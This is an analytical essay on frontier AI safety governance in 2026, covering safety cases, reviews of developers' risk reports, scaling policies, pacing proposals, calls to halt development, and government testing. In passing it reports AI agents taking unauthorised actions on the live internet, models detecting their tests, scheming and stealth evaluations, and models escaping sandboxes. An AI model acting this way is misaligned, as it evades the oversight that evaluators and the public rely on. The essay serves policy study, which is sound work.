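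Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against each safety case. They took the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. The two sides' biases probably would not cancel out as long as the developer has most of the information and far more staff. Clymer and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that regulators fund the opposing experts.

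OpenAI adopted an internal version of the safety case in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

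*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI's documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Those are trustworthiness and control arguments, as one would expect from a company that had just confirmed its first Critical model. A different employee then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

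Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to approve a run that one reviewer thinks is dangerous. The automatic pause also helps, but only when nobody answers an alert. Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff answered the June alert and let the run continue. The larger weakness is that the author, the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI. But the guidelines give auditors enough access to check whether the documentation is accurate, so much depends on who the auditors are and what they may publish.

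### What outside reviewers found

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme successfully because they failed tests of stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises how the company handled its own doubts. Google DeepMind had listed several and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports a formal assessment, which found that the test results only weakly confirmed that the models lacked the relevant abilities. The safety case was therefore less convincing than it looked, though the models may well have been harmless.

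METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. Because the model had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey couldn't support that rating. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

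Five people had given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result downwards. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic was using it to rule the threshold in or out. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and an answer option for chances below 1 percent.

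It also objected that the conclusion doesn't follow from the survey. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without full automation. A model that can't replace every researcher might therefore still cause the danger Anthropic was worried about.

The review led to one definite correction. The original version of METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, since one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote an updated version on the understanding that Anthropic would fix this in the public report. The conclusion stayed the same, and METR agreed with it, but for different reasons. By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had tested the model itself. Without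 that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

That result is valuable because readers of Anthropic's report alone would have thought the survey proved much more than it did. But the extra evidence came from releasing the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it. An outside review can prevent a mistake only if it finishes before the decision. METR began this one in March and published it in May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

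The reviewer also needs to be free to publish bad news. Anthropic made no redactions, but the terms of the pilot allowed it to veto publication, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request a review of the company's next report, in August, but did not, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that they would get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

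## What developers and governments should do under this uncertainty

Outside review can expose a weak safety argument, but someone must still decide what a developer may do in the meantime. Some people want to keep capability thresholds but have them trigger earlier, while others want to halt frontier development. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can predict and how well safeguards will work, and partly about what would be lost by a delay.

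### Early thresholds and stated risks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy started an argument among AI safety researchers in 2023. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger defended such policies, and Holden Karnofsky made a similar case in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on if-then commitments. Their approach requires tests that show when a model is getting close to being dangerous and safeguards that developers can finish in time, but it doesn't require anyone to forecast when a model will become dangerous.

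The best argument for getting companies to promise in advance to stop is that a company gives up profits it might earn in several years more readily than profits it is earning now. The promise should therefore be made before the dangerous model exists. Since developers can set the threshold for stopping at any level of capability, there should also be some level that tests can detect and that is still safe, even if higher levels are not, but finding that level is hard.

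Experience partly supports this. In its 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic says it led the company to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But one company could build the ASL-3 safeguards by itself, which may not be true of the safeguards for later levels.

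Siméon Campos objected in 2023 that a scaling policy should begin with a stated level of risk. Stelling and colleagues, including Campos, set out how that would work. A company first states the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs a measure of how dangerous the model is with a measure of how well the safeguards work, and uses a risk model to show that the safeguards keep the risk within the limit. If the company can't get the safeguards to the required level, it pauses.

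They give two reasons for stating the limit openly. A company that doesn't state one still chooses a level of risk through the safeguards it picks, but outsiders can't dispute a number they haven't seen. A stated limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. This matters because several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company appearing to do so.

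Christiano and Hubinger's side can reply that nobody can calculate the risk well enough. When the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, so is the capability threshold that a company derives from its risk limit. Companies therefore shouldn't let the calculation alone decide a release, but they should still publish the limit. When Google DeepMind redefined its alert threshold for biological weapons in 2025, a published limit would have helped outsiders see whether the company had learned something about the threat or had become willing to accept more risk.

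Companies could also do better without any new science. Anthropic had the highest overall score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, at 34 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

### Anthropic's move from promises to reports

Anthropic published the third version of its policy on 24 February 2026, after concluding that fixed thresholds had not worked as it had hoped.

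The thresholds proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question either. Anthropic could respond to this uncertainty by adding safeguards to its own models, but couldn't use it to persuade other companies and governments to act, which had been one of the policy's purposes.

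Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes its own plans in a roadmap, whose goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own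 systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep a central record of all critical development work and use AI to search it for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm, how its safeguards address those harms and how much risk remains. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

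The new approach depends less on prediction than the old one, because a company can report a doubtful case as doubtful, but it relies more on the company's willingness to act on what it reports. The best argument for it is that a promise nobody can keep is worth little. It is better for a company to state honestly how far it falls short than to write a standard it can easily pass. Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

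If-then commitments are meant for exactly the case where a company can't build the required safeguards. The old wording of Anthropic's commitment required it not to train or deploy the model in that case. Anthropic instead treated the difficulty of the safeguards as a reason to change the commitment, so critics who see a weakened promise are right about the wording. They might still be wrong about the company's conduct, since an organisation can do more than it has promised, but a policy with fewer binding terms gives them less to hold the company to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism of Anthropic by November from an AI safety community it once counted as its closest ally.

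Risk reports also have to be frequent enough to keep up with AI progress. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026, so they would grow about threefold between two reports six months apart. The reports are clearly a better way to inform the public, but they can replace a rule about when to stop only if somebody has the power to stop the company.

### Slowing down by agreement

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to prepare ways of "pacing" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability are developed. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy.

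Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Slower progress is appealing partly because it helps even if nobody knows where the danger begins. In the earlier calculation, a developer whose effective compute grew tenfold a year needed an 87-fold safety margin. If growth slowed to about threefold a year, it would need only a 37-fold margin, even without better tests.

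Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
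- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access employees have.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment when safety and security had not kept pace.

The waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better ones with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

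Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The complaint is fair because, although careful work would have prevented the misconfigured sandboxes of 2026, it may not be enough against a model that can defeat a properly configured sandbox.

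OpenAI made its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build more capable AI while limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure.

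With moving limits, nobody has to identify the dangerous level years ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger begins somewhere in the next hundredfold increase in effective compute, and that every point on a logarithmic scale is equally likely. A tenfold step then has a 50 percent chance of reaching the dangerous level, and a twofold step only a 15 percent chance. But about seven twofold steps cover the whole range, so small steps help only if somebody can tell, after each one, whether the safeguards are still good enough.

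Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to any scheme that requires a company to halt development when auditors reject its safety argument. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models.

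Westover's other main objection is that waiting until deployment to stop may be too late, even if auditors could judge every deployment perfectly. Once a company has nearly built a dangerous model, thieves may steal the recipe before the company deploys anything. A promise to stop later is also hard for other countries to believe, and by the time the company does stop, there may be too little time to negotiate. This is a strong objection to relying on deployment decisions alone, but a weaker one to Amodei's package, which also covers security, internal training and the use of new models in research.

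### What a delay buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much Anthropic's measures would slow progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rougher estimate of the slowdown from limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
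|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | A self-reinforcing surge in AI ability | About 1 year |

The first three figures are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland warns that the ranges for the longer wait are wide. The estimated delay from the six-week wait is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but even double the estimate would be less than a week.

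This is a serious criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI, but a weaker one of the delay as a way to prepare for a particular model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights before they existed, and it gained about six weeks. How useful those weeks are depends on what the staff accomplish. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including several senior capability leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. If they fix the main weaknesses by January, the delay will have been worth much more than three days. If they don't and Anthropic restarts on schedule anyway, that would show that it put the date ahead of the standard.

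Delay also lets competitors catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Westover argues that much Chinese progress comes from following American work, so a US pause would also slow Chinese companies, and the true loss is probably smaller.

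A more basic problem, according to Leicht (2026) in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is that people who favour pacing have not agreed on what it means. Supporters can therefore claim benefits that no mechanism would deliver, and opponents can attack measures that nobody proposed. As the table shows, someone who supports "pacing" could mean a delay of three days or of a year.

### The case for stopping

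Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, think that neither a slower race nor better thresholds will be enough. They expect somebody to build a dangerous model before developers learn to predict when a model becomes dangerous or to make it safe. They therefore want the United States and China to lead an international agreement that halts the advance of dangerous capabilities but lets people keep using today's safe systems.

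Their agreement still sets thresholds, but on the computation used in training. Inspectors can track AI chips and check how people use them, but they can't inspect a capability that doesn't exist yet. The limits would apply well before a model became dangerous, so the signatories wouldn't need to know exactly where the danger begins. A fixed limit would become less effective over time, however, because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same amount of computation. The proposal therefore also restricts dangerous AI research, which is harder to inspect than chips.

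The best argument for stopping is that regulating AI too heavily would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too lightly. KatjaGrace (2026) argues this in *Live disagreements with people around me*, adding that a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget to start again. Under the earlier rule for choosing a safety margin, if acting too late is 999 times as bad as acting too early, a developer should accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being late. No developer has enough experience with dangerous models to show that its margin is that reliable. If the true ratio is anywhere near 999 to 1, developers can't rely on thresholds, and their only option is to stop well short of them.

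Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht adds that a country makes a serious mistake if it halts and later resumes in a worse position.

The argument about authoritarian states is strong against an American halt with no agreement, but much weaker against a treaty that also binds China. Lifland proposes an intermediate course in which the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks a purely domestic slowdown couldn't make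 the risk very small, because that would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, thinks the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). He is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic overall, and warns against assuming that political will can't change. These seem the right questions to argue about. The evidence strongly supports MIRI's claim that nobody can yet say with much confidence how well dangerous capability thresholds can be predicted or how far safeguards can be trusted near them. There is far less evidence on whether two rival governments could verify a halt, and if one side secretly broke it, the less careful side could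 end up ahead.

### Governments as testers

A developer that sets its own thresholds also decides whether it has crossed them. Governments could take over part of that job, and a California law and a Microsoft proposal differ widely on how much.

California's SB-53, passed in 2025, lets companies design their own safety measures. They have to disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains this as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed, so the law tries to produce the missing evidence first.

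This modest aim suits poor predictions, since lawmakers don't have to decide today which ability will be dangerous in three years. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. But according to the study, SB-53 should not be the final step. California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. How well the law works also depends on choices the state has yet to make, such as which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. If companies can satisfy the law with vague frameworks, the government will have little to verify.

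Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes much more. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release and would set the standards for safety and robustness. They would also limit autonomous AI research, tightening the limits as the systems become more capable and need less human direction. Legislation passed in advance would give governments authority to demand information, safeguards or monitoring, and if necessary to restrict access to computing power. For high-consequence systems, Microsoft wants a mechanism outside the model that can pause, isolate or shut it down.

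The strongest reason to involve governments is their knowledge. Microsoft points to their expertise and sensitive data, which are relevant to the weakest parts of a company's risk estimate, such as how many groups want a biological weapon or how hard a foreign state would try to steal a model. A government can also compare rival companies' models under the same conditions, and its testers don't lose sales when a model fails a test.

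Having a public agency test models makes the judgement more independent, but government testers face the same technical limits as company testers. They can't prove that they have seen everything a model can do, and a model may detect their tests as easily as anyone else's. AISI is a government body with some of the best testers in the world, and agents in its own tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

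A requirement to test before release would also come too late for some dangers. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, and OpenAI was already running Astra internally when it realised the model might be Critical. Microsoft's limits on autonomous research would cover part of this gap, and Amodei's proposal would cover more because it would let the government block training and internal use.

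Critics worry about how officials would use such powers. Westover points out that when safety arguments are complicated and there is no settled standard for judging them, an auditor could favour one company over another that is equally dangerous. Following Microsoft's advice to build on practices already emerging in industry could also lead governments to adopt tests that the companies designed. Lifland accepts that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable but still prefers giving governments the power to block a model over trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. That is persuasive as long as the agency has its own experts and publishes its reasons. Otherwise, government approval could make a weak safety argument look stronger than it is.

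### What would change the case

These positions overlap. Amodei's legislation includes capability thresholds and government testing, and Lifland supports several of its provisions but also wants a pause. Each position still depends on a claim that evidence could undermine.

| Position | Main claim it rests on | Finding that would most weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep thresholds and trigger them early | Tests give a warning while a model is still safe | A model causes severe harm after passing well below every alarm |
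| Publish risk reports instead of fixed promises | Companies act on the risks they report | Outside reviewers repeatedly find serious risks and the company carries on regardless |
| Pace development by agreement | Safeguards catch up when progress slows | After a long slowdown, safeguards are as far behind as before |
| Stop before the line | Nobody can show in time that a highly capable model is safe | A method correctly distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, including models that try to deceive it |
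| Have governments set and test the levels | Independent testers judge risk better than developers do | Government testers miss the same dangers as the companies, even with full access |
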